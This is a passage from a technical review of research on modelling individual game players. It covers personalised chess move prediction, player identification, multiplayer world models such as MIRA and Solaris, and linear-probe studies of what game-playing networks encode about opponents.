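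Accuracy also ignores everything except a model's first choice. In the position with the 50–30–20 split, a model that gives the top move a probability of 99% is as accurate as one that gets all three probabilities right. Perplexity does distinguish them. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) instead compares the overall distribution of a player's moves with the model's, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. Adapting Maia-2 to 16 champions raised its average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5% and reduced its distance from the champions from 0.159 to 0.141. Adding search cut the distance to 0.101, but accuracy fell to 26.3%. It is hard to believe that the model became more like the champions while matching far fewer of their moves, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that search may simply have smoothed the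 distribution.

### Predicting one particular person

The first large-scale attempt to model individual players, in 2022, fine-tuned a separate copy of Maia for each of 400 players. According to Carlson, this improved accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but needed at least 5,000 games per player. With 1,000 games, the personal model often did worse than ordinary Maia. Tang and colleagues estimate that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many games.

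Maia4All needs about 20 games from a new player. It adapts Maia-2 in two stages. In the first, the researchers pick "prototype" players with long histories, spread evenly over the rating range, give each a separate embedding, and retrain the whole network on their games. In the second, another network compares the new player's games with those of the prototypes. The new player's embedding starts as a weighted average of the most similar prototypes' embeddings. Training then adjusts only that embedding, so there are few numbers to learn from the player's games.

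On players who were not prototypes, Maia-2 predicted moves with 51.5% accuracy. Maia4All reached 53.2% with about 20 games per player and 53.7% with about 500, while perplexity fell from 4.53 to 4.30 and 4.23 respectively. Skipping the first stage and fitting the new embedding directly gave only 51.9% with either 20 or 500 games. Tang and colleagues call Maia4All 250 times more data-efficient than the 2022 method. That is a fair comparison of how many games each method needs before it helps at all, but Maia4All's gain with 20 games is under 2 points, less than half the gain Carlson gives for the older method.

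*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) reports a bigger improvement across 47,864 chess players. All the players share one network with 32 small add-on modules. Each player has a "style vector" of 256 numbers that determines how to mix the modules. Adding style vectors raised average accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%, although accuracy for individual players ranged from 45% to 69%. Training took about 12 seconds of computing per player, compared with 20 minutes for a separate network.

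Some of that improvement probably comes from capturing skill rather than style. The network without style vectors receives the board but no ratings, so a vector can help just by encoding how good the player is. The vectors clearly do encode skill. When Omi and colleagues gradually moved a weak player's vector towards a strong player's, the resulting model's win rate against the strong player's model rose to about half. Carlson's base model already had the players' ratings, and adding a personal vector gained only 0.2 points for players rated above 3000.

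Omi and colleagues also found averaging in style vectors. They trained one vector on the pooled games of two players, and it came out close to the average of the players' own vectors. In one example, the model's measured style also fell between those of the two players. A model trained on a group's games may therefore play in a style that no one in the group has.

### Recognising players and estimating their strength

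Models are much better at recognising a player from many moves than at predicting a single move. To identify each of the 47,864 players, Omi and colleagues fitted a new style vector to 100 new games by that player and found the closest match among the vectors already learned. The match was correct 94.4% of the time. For players the network had not trained on, accuracy was 87.6% among 10,000 candidates. In Maia4All, Tang and colleagues used about 20 games to pick the right player from 1,100 with 89% accuracy, even after removing the first five moves by each side, where habits are easiest to spot.

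Players can be recognized accurately even if the differences between them are tiny. Suppose a model of one player gives each of that player's moves a probability just 0.5% higher, in relative terms, than a model of a rival does. That difference is too small to help predict the next move. But 100 games contain about 4,000 decisions, and if we treat them as independent, the combined evidence favors the player's own model by $1.005^{4000}$, or more than 400 million to one. Recognition is an extreme case of inferring a player's type, with one type for each person, and it doesn't require any idea of why the player makes those moves.

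The same arithmetic can estimate how strong someone is. Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, took imitation models of several skill levels and calculated the typical probability that each level $j$ gives to a player's $k$ moves:

$$G_j = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi_j(a_i \mid h_i)\right)^{1/k}.$$

This is the product from Bayes' rule with skill levels as the types, except for the root, which makes games of different lengths comparable. Kuboki and colleagues gave all the values of $G_j$ to a second model, along with a separate strength score and a measure of mistakes, rather than choosing the level with the highest $G_j$, because the best-fitting level isn't always the most informative. For example, a model of strong Go players gives similar probabilities to the moves of the top two ranks, 8 dan and 9 dan. A model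 of much weaker players separates them better because it gives even lower probabilities to 9-dan moves than to 8-dan moves.

Given 20 games, the method identified the correct rank group 91.7% of the time in Go, which had 11 groups, and 86.2% of the time in chess, which had eight. Without the imitation models, these figures fell to 86.4% and 82.2%. However, each set of 20 came from the pooled games of everyone in a rank group, so individual quirks would have tended to cancel out. Accuracy on 20 games by one person could be lower.

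### Can separate models of two players predict their games?

A player's style vector comes from games against many opponents. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) tested whether it still works against a new opponent, using eight elite grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen, Fabiano Caruana and Wesley So. Hanna withheld every game between any two of them, which left 1,609 real games for comparison across 28 pairs, with 25 to 131 games per pair.

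The published Maia-3 might have trained on some of these games, so Hanna trained a network of the same design from scratch. It trained first on Lichess games, excluding those from the eight players' known accounts, and then on games broadcast from elite tournaments, excluding any that involved the eight. Hanna then personalised this generic network in two ways, using each player's games against opponents outside the eight.

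- The first method, M1, replaces the embedding of the player's rating with a learned vector of 128 numbers. This can change the probability of every move.
- The second, M2, takes the generic network's five most probable moves and re-ranks them. It adds to the score $\ell_i$ of each move an amount that depends on how well the move's features $\phi_i$ match the player's style vector $u_p$: $\tilde{\ell}_i = \ell_i + \sigma\sqrt{32}\cos(\phi_i, u_p)$, where $\sigma$ is a learned constant.

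In a first check of both methods, each of the eight players' vectors predicted that player's held-out moves against outsiders better than any of the other seven vectors did. The differences were tiny. Under M1, the correct vector made the average move about 0.4% more probable than the wrong ones did.

Hanna then had the models play each other. Each pair played 10,000 games with both models personalised, 10,000 with neither, and 10,000 with each model personalised alone. The program always chose among the five most probable moves and penalised bad ones, dividing a move's weight by about seven if it was one pawn worse than the best of the five. This kept the level of play high but, Hanna found, also made the players harder to tell apart.

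To compare the simulated games with the real ones, Hanna used the total variation distance,

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. One comparison covered results (wins, draws and losses) and the other covered families of openings, such as the Sicilian Defence.

| Method | Measure | Distance, neither personalised | Distance, both personalised | Pairs that improved | Rank of correct assignment, out of 40,320 |
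|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Results | 0.164 | 0.150 | 22 of 28 | 143 |
| M1 | Openings | 0.554 | 0.537 | 22 of 28 | 1,789 |
| M2 | Results | 0.163 | 0.163 | 13 of 28 | 8,096 |
| M2 | Openings | 0.555 | 0.437 | 27 of 28 | 1 |

M2 recovered much of the players' choice of openings but nothing about their results. M1 brought the results closer to the real ones and helped slightly with openings. After seeing these numbers, Hanna tried combining the two. The combination kept most of both gains, with distances of 0.152 for results and 0.444 for openings.

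The last column tests whether it matters which model is matched with which player. Personalisation might have helped only by making all eight models play more like top grandmasters, in which case swapping them would make little difference. Hanna therefore tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight learned players to the eight names. Under M2, the correct assignment matched the real games' openings better than any other, but it ranked 8,096th for results, just outside the best fifth, which is little evidence that identity mattered. Under M1, it ranked 143rd for results, but the distances were close together, with the correct assignment scoring 0.150 against an average of 0.156.

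Even a perfect model would differ somewhat from a sample of 25 or 50 real games by chance. Hanna estimated this effect for openings at 0.381 with the generic models and 0.319 with M2, so perhaps half of M2's improvement came from having a distribution that small samples match more easily. The assignment test suggests that this doesn't explain all of the improvement. Shuffling the players shouldn't make their openings much more or less varied overall, yet the average distance across all assignments was 0.580, which is worse than with no personalisation. The comparison of results is also limited because the simulated players never resign or agree a draw, as real grandmasters do.

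Each model represents the opponent only by a rating. Under M1, the probabilities for player $p$ depend on the recent positions, $p$'s own vector and the opponent's rating. Given the same recent positions, the model of Carlsen would play the same way against Caruana as against any other player with Caruana's rating. If Carlsen saves a particular opening for Caruana, the model can't learn this from his games against outsiders. Maia4All discards even the opponent's actual rating and sets it equal to the player's own.

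M2's success with openings comes from combining the two players' separate habits. Personalising one player of each pair reduced the distance by 0.053, personalising the other reduced it by 0.066, and personalising both reduced it by 0.118, almost exactly the sum. The opponents were new to the models, but the openings were not, because the players had used them against other people. Predicting these openings is much easier than predicting how a player would respond to something the log does not contain. Hanna could not tell how much of the remaining distance came from imperfect models of individuals and how much from behaviour specific to a pair.

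### What changes in a team game

Style vectors also work in a fast video game. Omi and colleagues trained a model on 2.2 million one-on-one Rocket League matches to predict eight controls at once. Personalisation raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%, and given 100 matches, the model identified the right player out of 2,000 in 86.7% of cases. But the model received the exact state of the opponent's car, and there were no teammates.

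*Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (Durst, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studies a game with both teammates and hidden opponents. Its bot, MLMove, learned from 123 hours of professional play on one Counter-Strike map, in the part of each round after one team has planted a bomb. That team must protect the bomb until it explodes, while the other tries to defuse it. Every 125 milliseconds, MLMove predicts a movement for each player from 97 options: standing still, or moving in one of 16 directions at one of three speeds, with or without a jump. Hand-written rules control aiming and shooting.

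The logs did not record which movement keys players pressed, so the researchers inferred the movements from changes in position and speed. The logs also left out information that players acted on, including who could see whom and what teammates said to each other, and the researchers added features to approximate both. MLMove receives the positions of all ten players, including enemies behind walls. It therefore predicts a player's movement partly from facts the player may not have known, which could give a bot a suspiciously good sense of where to go.

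Including earlier positions improved predictions in chess, but including earlier states mostly made the Counter-Strike bot worse, because it tended to repeat what it had just been doing, much as Yue and colleagues' model did. Durst and colleagues compared 1,430 simulated rounds with real ones, measuring how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other. With earlier states in the input, this distance rose from 8.2 to 11.8 for where players spent their time and from 4.9 to 7.7 for how long they survived. Only the number of shots per kill became more realistic. MLMove therefore uses only the current state. Its bots have no record of where they have already looked, and expert viewers noticed them going back to check areas they had already cleared.

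Cutting the connections between players inside the network also made the bots' positions less realistic, raising the first distance from 8.2 to 10.3. Professionals' movements evidently depend on where the other players are. An earlier cloned bot showed no teamwork, but it learned from a practice mode where players don't need it.

MLMove's bots show some teamwork. Durst and colleagues counted rounds in which two attackers approached from different directions, and rounds in which three defenders spread out to cover different routes. MLMove's counts typically differed from the human counts by 27% for the attackers and 13% for the defenders, compared with 55% and 42% for a bot with hand-written movement rules. Fifteen people who watched videos of eight rounds ranked MLMove as more human-like than the hand-written bot and the game's own bots, but less human-like than the real players. Experts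 among them saw bots take advantage of an enemy who was busy fighting a teammate, but also hang back when a teammate needed support.

These patterns do not require a shared plan. MLMove produces a separate set of probabilities for each player, and the bots cannot agree on a plan. If professionals on one side of a building usually advance when a teammate is on the other side, a model that has learned this regularity will produce a flanking attack. The difference between following this regularity and sharing a plan would show if the teammate stopped halfway for a reason the players had discussed over voice chat, because the log would contain the pause but not the conversation.

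## How do learned world models represent the other players?

Durst and colleagues' Counter-Strike bots choose where to move, and the game computes what happens next. A world model has to predict what happens next itself, usually as video. Most multiplayer world models built in 2026 don't predict the players' actions, because they receive every player's actions as input.

### Other players as part of the scenery

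Microsoft's World and Human Action Model (2025) learned from matches between teams of four. *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model takes one player's controls as input and treats the other players as part of the environment. When a user presses "forward", one character advances, and the model generates the actions of the other seven.

A model that receives only one player's actions has to predict what the other players will do, so it learns a blend of the game's rules and those players' policies. To draw an enemy coming round a corner at a sensible moment, it must have learned something about when enemies do that. But users can't separate the policies from the rules, so they can't take over the enemy or test what would have happened if the enemy had turned back. When a forecast is wrong, it is also hard to tell whether the model mispredicted the player or the physics.

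Hu and colleagues trained models of this kind on Rocket League matches between two teams of two cars. They point out that such a model must track the other three cars even when they are off screen, which they call "a form of theory of mind". The model often failed to keep track of whether a car existed, a more basic task than predicting what its driver will do. If a car stayed out of view for longer than the model's short memory, it was often gone when the camera turned back. Cars also sometimes merged into the ball and didn't reappear when the ball rolled on.

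### Models that receive everyone's actions

*Solaris* (Savva, Michel and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of two-player Minecraft that takes both players' recent views and actions and generates the next frames for both. The network processes each player's keys and mouse movements separately, then combines information from the two views in shared attention layers, where a learned label marks which data belong to which player. The researchers started with an existing model of single-player games and trained it further on more than 2,000 hours of people playing Minecraft, then on 12.64 million frames from pairs of scripted bots that built, mined, fought and travelled together.

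Solaris represents another player as a stream of key presses and some pixels in roughly the last second of video. Savva and colleagues tested it by having a vision-language model judge the generated videos by answering questions about them. In one test, a player turns away from the other player and then back, while the other keeps watching. The judge checks that the watching player disappears from the first player's view and then returns. Solaris passed 62.5% of the time, but only 37.5% when both players turned away and back. Savva and colleagues say that when players leave each other's field of view, the model loses track of what the players share and their paths start to diverge.

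Other systems keep a shared record of the match outside the video. *MultiGen* (Po, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model of the shooter Doom, records a map and the position and direction of every active player, and each player's copy of the model draws a view from that record. *MASS* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) records the whole game as a list of entries, such as each snake's body and heading in Snake. One network updates the list and another draws any view on request. With this design, the system ran a game with 1,024 players for 10,000 steps. *WorldCast* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each Counter-Strike 2 player a separate machine, and the machines exchange player states and generated images once a second. Odyssey's Agora-1 also simulates several players, but *Multics* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classes it with Solaris and MIRA as a model that generates all the views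 jointly.

The shared records make players easier to track, but they contain no plans or beliefs. WorldCast predicts the other players' positions over the next second from their movement keys, ignoring walls and slopes, and corrects the positions afterwards. In the 1,024-player version of Snake, the input for each snake includes the moves that nearby snakes are about to make.

### Why accurate video doesn't show that a model predicts players

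A model that receives the actions of all $n$ players only has to learn $T(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^n)$, the rules of the game, which don't depend on the players' policies. Given the recorded actions, such a model could reproduce every match in a log perfectly without learning anything about when or why players act as they do.

Cai and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two kinds of knowledge. In an online game, a player's machine sometimes stops receiving updates from the server and has to continue the game without them. They simulated such gaps in Snake and scored how well the objects in the player's view matched the server's version, with 1 being a perfect match. In one condition, the machine received every player's actions. In the other, it received only the local player's actions and was set to treat everyone else as pressing nothing.

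| Missing updates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's actions supplied | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Only the local player's actions | 0.815 | 0.652 | 0.604 | 0.429 |

The model had learned the rules well enough to make no errors over eight steps, but without the other players' actions, its prediction of the game state was less than half right by the end. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the missing actions, though some of it may come from new food, which the isolated machine also can't predict. The gap between the two rows would be a good measure of an opponent model, because predicting the other snakes' moves well would bring the second row closer to the first.

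Scores for video quality are even less informative, because they can be good when the players are in the wrong place or missing. Ye and colleagues retrained Solaris on their own Counter-Strike data and compared it with WorldCast. The two scored similarly on PSNR, which measures how closely each pixel matches the recording (15.66 for Solaris and 16.17 for WorldCast). But WorldCast drew 81.7% of the visible players within one body width of where they should have been, and Solaris drew 5.6%. When the researchers switched off WorldCast's input for the other players' positions, the share of players in the right place fell from 76.3% to zero, while PSNR only fell from 15.54 to 15.34. Other players usually fill a small part of the screen, so they have little effect on a score averaged over pixels. A different measure, which compares the statistics of whole clips, did get much worse.

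Cai and colleagues found the same problem in Snake. One alternative to MASS produced images nearly as close to the real ones as MASS's were, with a perceptual error of 0.123 against 0.098. But a program that reads the state of the game from an image scored 0.764 on MASS's images and zero on the alternative's.

With a limited training budget, Hu and colleagues' single-player model produced more realistic images than any of the multiplayer models that received all four players' actions, even though the single-player model had to guess what three of the four cars would do. The order reversed when they doubled the budget. Image realism evidently depended more on the amount of training than on whether the model had to guess.

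Tests of consistency between views are better because they at least check that players appear where they should. Po and colleagues made each simulated player follow recorded actions and checked whether the opponent appeared in view at the right times. MultiGen was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a model that generated both views as a split screen. But the recorded actions had already determined where both players would go, so the test measures whether the model can draw an opponent in the right place, not whether it can predict what the opponent will do next.

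### How MIRA works

MIRA also takes every player's actions as input, but a step in its training makes it predict the players too. It models two-against-two Rocket League and generates all four players' views at once.

1. An encoder compresses each player's video into a grid of vectors, ten times a second. Each vector covers a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. The encoder builds on a pretrained image network, which made long simulations more stable.
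2. The model stacks the four grids into one tall grid. Attention within a single moment covers the whole stack, so information about a car in one view can affect how the model draws it in another. Attention over time looks only at earlier moments.
3. Each player has nine keys. The model turns each player's key presses into an embedding and joins the four embeddings in a fixed order that matches the order of the views. The result, combined with a number describing how noisy the current frame is, forms a vector $c$.
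4. In every block of the network, $c$ rescales and shifts the normalised activations $x$, giving $(1+\gamma(c))\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + \beta(c)$. The same $c$ applies to every position in every view, so the model has to learn for itself that player 3's boost key moves player 3's car.
5. Starting from random noise, the model produces the next grid for each view in a few steps. A decoder turns each grid into two frames of video. The new grids then enter a window that holds the last 20, or two seconds of play, and the oldest ones drop out.

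If $z_t^p$ is the grid for player $p$ at step $t$, the model learns

$$p_\theta\left(z_{t+1}^{1:4} \mid z_{\le t}^{1:4},\, a_{\le t}^{1:4}\right).$$

The version in the public demo has 5 billion parameters, plus 600 million for the encoder and decoder. It runs at 20 frames per second on a single Nvidia B200 chip and takes about 70 milliseconds to produce two frames for every player. Hu and colleagues trained it for 30,000 steps on single views and then for 100,000 steps on all four players' views together.

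Errors compound when a world model uses its own output as input, as they do in a cloned policy. Hu and colleagues reduce this by adding a different random amount of noise to each frame during training, so the model learns to predict from imperfect frames. Image quality then held steady over simulations of five minutes, the longest they measured.

The training data are about 10,000 hours of play from 82,983 matches, many more than the public *Rocket Science* dataset lists. A separate copy of the bot Nexto drove each car. Nexto learned to play by reinforcement learning and reads the positions and speeds of everything on the pitch directly from the game.

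### How MIRA drives a car that nobody controls

During training, Hu and colleagues randomly replace some players' action embeddings with a learned token that means "absent". The recorded video still shows what those players did, so the model has to predict their behaviour from the scene. This is action dropout. If only player 1's actions remain, and we leave out earlier actions to keep the formula short, the model has to learn

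$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_{\le t}, a^1) = \sum_{a^2, a^3, a^4} p(a^2, a^3, a^4 \mid z_{\le t}, a^1)\; p(z_{t+1} \mid z_{\le t}, a^1, a^2, a^3, a^4).$$

The first factor inside the sum is a prediction of what the other players will do. A network trained with action dropout therefore has to represent the other players' policies when their actions are hidden, but not when it receives everyone's actions.

When someone plays the demo, the absent token stands in for every player without a controller, and the model generates video in which those cars drive themselves, but it never outputs key presses for them. Hu and colleagues call this "a limited form of agent modeling". It removes the need to train a separate bot.

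Training for the demo model dropped each player's actions 10% of the time. If the drops were independent, about 66% of training examples include all four players' actions, and only about one in 280 includes exactly one player's. That rare case matches a game in which one person plays and the model controls the other three cars, which is probably common in the demo. The dataset is so large that it may still contain enough of these examples.

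A subtler problem with the formula is that the prediction of the other players depends partly on $a^1$, which in the training data comes from a bot with complete information. For example, if Nexto turns back to defend because an opponent is lining up a shot, the model could learn to treat the turn as a sign that a shot is coming. When a person turns back for no good reason, the model may then make the opponent more likely to shoot, as if the opponent were responding to a decision it could not yet have seen. The effect may be small, because the four views already show most of what Nexto reads from the game, but nobody has measured it.

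### Does MIRA have a theory of mind?

Hu and colleagues say that MIRA "emulates a theory of mind for players whose actions are withheld". Their evidence is that a car that receives no commands keeps moving and contests the ball "as a real player would". They also say that the model recovers the bots' complex decisions from pixels alone, although the bots had access to the full game state. They report no measurement for either claim.

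None of the paper's other evaluations measures how well the model drives a car that nobody controls. The measures of video quality, and a probe that compares the positions of the cars and ball with the real ones, use simulations in which the model receives the recorded actions. Human raters compared clips generated from the same actions. Another measure checks whether the generated video shows the keys that the player pressed, but Hu and colleagues applied it to the single-player model. A linear probe of the network's activations recovers the ball's position, with an error of about 14 metres for the largest model on a pitch about 100 metres long.

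It is quite likely that MIRA has learned a reasonable policy for those cars. Action dropout works much like behaviour cloning, and the amount of data is huge. Cloned Counter-Strike bots learned to position themselves convincingly from 123 hours of play. A theory of mind is a much stronger claim, though, and the training data make it almost impossible to support:

- All four cars follow the same policy, so there are no different types of player to tell apart.
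- Every player has the same goal, apart from which net to aim at.
- Nexto sees everything, so it never acts on a false belief about where the ball or another car is. A model can predict it perfectly without distinguishing between what is true and what a player believes.

That leaves two of the four earlier claims, predicting the next action and possibly predicting responses to situations outside the log. MIRA is also limited by its two-second window. Even if the players had different styles, it could not use an opponent's behavior from a minute earlier, whereas ToMnet could use an agent's past episodes to predict its behavior in the next one.

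MIRA's mistakes suggest that it relies heavily on what the bots usually do. In about 40 minutes of play by people, Hu and colleagues counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had commanded. The clearest example is the kickoff, which the bots nearly always start by boosting towards the ball. The model sometimes makes a person's car do the same when the person holds back, even though it receives that person's commands. If the bots' usual behaviour can override explicit commands, it probably has at least as much influence on a car for which the model receives none.

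The model has a similar problem with the ball. When no one touches the ball for a while, it tends to speed up and roll towards a goal, because a ball at rest is rare in the data. A player who parks inside the goal, which the bots never do, can make one of the four views turn into noise until the model recovers.

Hu and colleagues also report evidence that MIRA generalises. It can keep a scene stable when every car sits still, which never happens in the training matches. It also stays coherent when people play, even though they press keys less often and less regularly than the bots. Both results are good signs that the model has learned how commands affect cars, but they don't show whether the other three cars respond sensibly to a person who plays unlike Nexto.

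### What would a proper test measure?

The simplest test would start the model from matches it has not seen and withhold one car's actions. Hu and colleagues have a tool that detects which keys a player is pressing from 0.4 seconds of video. Researchers could use it to identify the keys in MIRA's generated video and compare them with the keys Nexto actually pressed. The comparison would have to be short, because the simulated match will diverge from the real one after a second or two.

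The score would mean little without baselines. One baseline would be to repeat the previous key presses, which Yue and colleagues found is enough to predict most of the next ones. Driving straight at the ball would be another good baseline, since "contesting the ball" is much of what the paper describes. The interesting cases are when Nexto does something else, such as leaving the ball to a teammate or going back to defend.

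Over longer periods, researchers could compare how often the car reaches the ball first, gives away a goal or runs out of boost in the real game and in MIRA. This is possible only because the players are bots, so researchers can start the real game many times from the same position with Nexto in the car and run MIRA equally often.

Hu and colleagues' unused data would be ideal for testing how the model responds to situations outside its training log. In the last five days of recording, they gave some cars random key presses, or none at all, for parts of a match. The 16,425 matches with at least one such car were not used to train the models in the paper. The normal cars in those matches show how Nexto responds to a teammate that has stopped playing. If MIRA's uncontrolled cars respond in the same way, the model has learned more than which movements usually follow which scenes. Researchers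 could also make one of MIRA's cars turn back at random moments and check whether the opponents change their behavior before they could have reacted to the turn. If they do, MIRA is using the player's commands to infer what the opponents are doing.

Testing whether a model represents players' beliefs would require different players, each of whom sees only their own screen. MIRA receives all four screens, so when a car approaches a driver from behind and only another player's screen shows it, MIRA might wrongly predict that the driver will dodge instead of carrying on. This test would be a multiplayer version of the swap experiment with ToMnet.

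### Giving the teammate a separate part of the model

In MIRA, the same network predicts the ball and the uncontrolled cars, and no particular part of it represents another player. *Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes a world model with a separate part for a teammate. The model extends Dreamer, a family of world models in which an agent learns by practising in imagined continuations of a game.

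A Dreamer model keeps a memory $h_t$ of what has happened so far and a latent vector $z_t$ that describes the current situation. Leroy-Stone splits the vector in two:

$$z_t = [z_t^{\text{env}},\, z_t^{\text{team}}].$$

One decoder reconstructs what the agent sees from $z_t^{\text{env}}$. Another uses $z_t^{\text{team}}$ to predict the probability of each action the teammate $j$ might take next, written $\hat{\pi}_t^j(a)$. The agent's action and the teammate's action then update the memory together. The teammate part adds its own loss to Dreamer's usual ones. If $a_t^j$ is the action the teammate actually took, the loss at step $t$ is

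$$-\log \hat{\pi}_t^j(a_t^j) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t).$$

The first term is the behaviour-cloning loss. In the second, $q_t$ is the model's current probability distribution for the teammate vector, $p_t$ is the distribution it predicted a moment earlier, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ. This term discourages abrupt changes in the description of the teammate, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

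The agent practises with different kinds of partner by sampling different values of $z_t^{\text{team}}$ in imagined games. With a real partner, it infers the vector from the partner's actions and uses it to choose its own actions. When the partner changes, the model should only have to update its description of the teammate, whereas in an ordinary world model the new partner would look like a change in how the world works.

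Leroy-Stone presents this as a proposal and reports no experiments. The planned tests start with simple particle games, to check whether the model separates the teammate from the physics. Overcooked would then test how well the agent works with partners it has never met, immediately and after a few interactions. A collection of games called Melting Pot would test it in a wider range of social situations.

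The separation between the environment and teammate vectors is the part most likely to fail. The first decoder has to reconstruct everything the agent sees from $z_t^{\text{env}}$ alone, so in Overcooked the environment vector has to contain the other cook's position. The loss doesn't stop it from also containing clues about where the cook is going. The teammate vector only has to help predict the next action. Leroy-Stone hopes it will capture character and intent, but a vector recording that the cook is carrying an onion and walking left could score well without capturing either. In Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues' experiments, an encoder trained only to predict the opponent's next action was generally weak.

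Researchers could test whether the model separates the partner from the kitchen by swapping one partner's teammate vector for another's in the middle of an imagined game. If it does, the kitchen should stay the same and the cook should start behaving like the other partner. When the partners are bots, researchers could put the second bot into the same kitchen and compare its behavior with what the model imagined.

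## What do these networks encode about the other player?

Leroy-Stone's proposed world model has a vector reserved for the teammate, but most networks have no such vector. Whatever they have learned about players is mixed with other information in their activations, the numbers that each layer computes. Researchers look for it with linear probes, like the one that recovered the ball's position from MIRA.

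### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, researchers freeze a trained network and run it on many positions for which they already know the answer to some question, such as whether White is a strong player. For each position they record the vector of activations $x$ from one layer, then train a simple classifier to predict the answer $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx).$$

Training changes only the weights $W$. If the classifier is accurate on new positions, the layer contains the answer in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

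A probe can score well even if the network has learned nothing, because the probe itself is trained. A network with random weights still passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a probe can find clues in that or learn which answers are most common. Researchers therefore train a second probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network. Only the difference in accuracy between the two probes reflects what the network learned. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used probes to identify what stood on each square of a chessboard. They were right 99.6% of the time on the trained network and about 75% of the time on a random one, where they probably did that well because many squares are empty or still hold their original piece.

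A probe also can't show that the network uses the information it contains. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. They can add a vector that represents a property ("steering"), set some activations to zero ("ablation"), or replace them with activations from a slightly different position ("activation patching").

### Which pieces belong to whom

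In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. OthelloGPT is a small language model that learned to predict the next legal move from lists of earlier moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only about 75% accuracy. When they changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99.6%. Probes on a randomised network reached about 35%. The labels matter because the same pattern of activations stands for black on one turn and white on the next, and a single weighted sum can't switch between the two.

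The network also uses this information. Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the activations to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Knowing which discs belong to the opponent is the least a network could know about another player. A network needs this just to follow the rules of Othello, because it determines which moves are legal. OthelloGPT was trained on games of random legal moves, so the players had no skill, style or goal for it to learn about. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) points out that such games involve no long-term strategy.

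### How strong a player is

Karvonen's chess model learned from games played by people, so its training data included players of different skill levels. The larger of its two versions has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. It learned to predict the next character in plain-text records of 16 million Lichess games and never received the players' ratings.

A probe estimated White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35 with an average error of 150 points. The error was small partly because most of the games involved players rated between 1550 and 1900, and a probe on a random network was off by only 215 points. Karvonen therefore tried the easier and more clear-cut task of classifying White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the random network.

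To test whether the model uses its estimate, Karvonen subtracted the average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from those in 2,000 games by strong players. The difference is a "skill vector", and a second version came from the probe's weights. The table shows how often the model beat the weakest level of Stockfish, rated roughly 1300, across 5,000 games.

| Start of the game | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
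|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The vector helped most in games that opened with random moves. One explanation Karvonen gives is that a game with a nonsensical opening looks like a game between weak players, so the model predicts weak moves even though it can produce better ones. The result supports Monroe and colleagues' suggestion that earlier moves help Maia-3 because they carry information about the player.

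It is less clear whose skill the model estimates. The probe was trained on White's ratings, but online opponents usually have similar ratings, so it might be detecting the general standard of play in the game. The edit can't distinguish between these possibilities because it was applied to every character in the game, including the opponent's moves. Games between badly mismatched players would be a better test. If the model keeps two estimates, raising only Black's should change its predictions for Black's moves but not for White's.

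### Does Leela represent the opponent's reply?

Strong players choose a move partly by working out how the opponent will answer it. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally searches through many continuations, but its neural network plays well without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network looks ahead internally.

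The test used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a much weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. The network sees only the starting position. A probe that compares activations on pairs of squares identified where White's second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a random network.

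Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to show that the network uses this information. They altered each puzzle slightly, then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. On average, doing this in layer 10 for the square of the player's second move cut the probability of the correct first move from, for example, 50% to 13%. Patching the squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect.

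In most of these puzzles, the opponent's reply captures on the square where the first move landed, so the two moves are hard to tell apart. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted longer puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. Probes identified the opponent's replies with high accuracy, although they were less accurate on the opponent's second reply than on the player's move after it. But patching never showed a significant direct effect for a reply that landed on a different square from the other moves.

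The opponent's reply can be decoded from the network, but nobody has shown that the network uses it directly. Patching could miss such use, because it measures how much lower the network rates the correct first move, and as Jenner and colleagues point out, erasing the opponent's best reply wouldn't lower that rating. The replies in their puzzles were also nearly forced, so the network may have had little to work out. A better experiment would replace the representation of a harmless reply with that of one that refutes the first move, and check whether the network then avoids that move.

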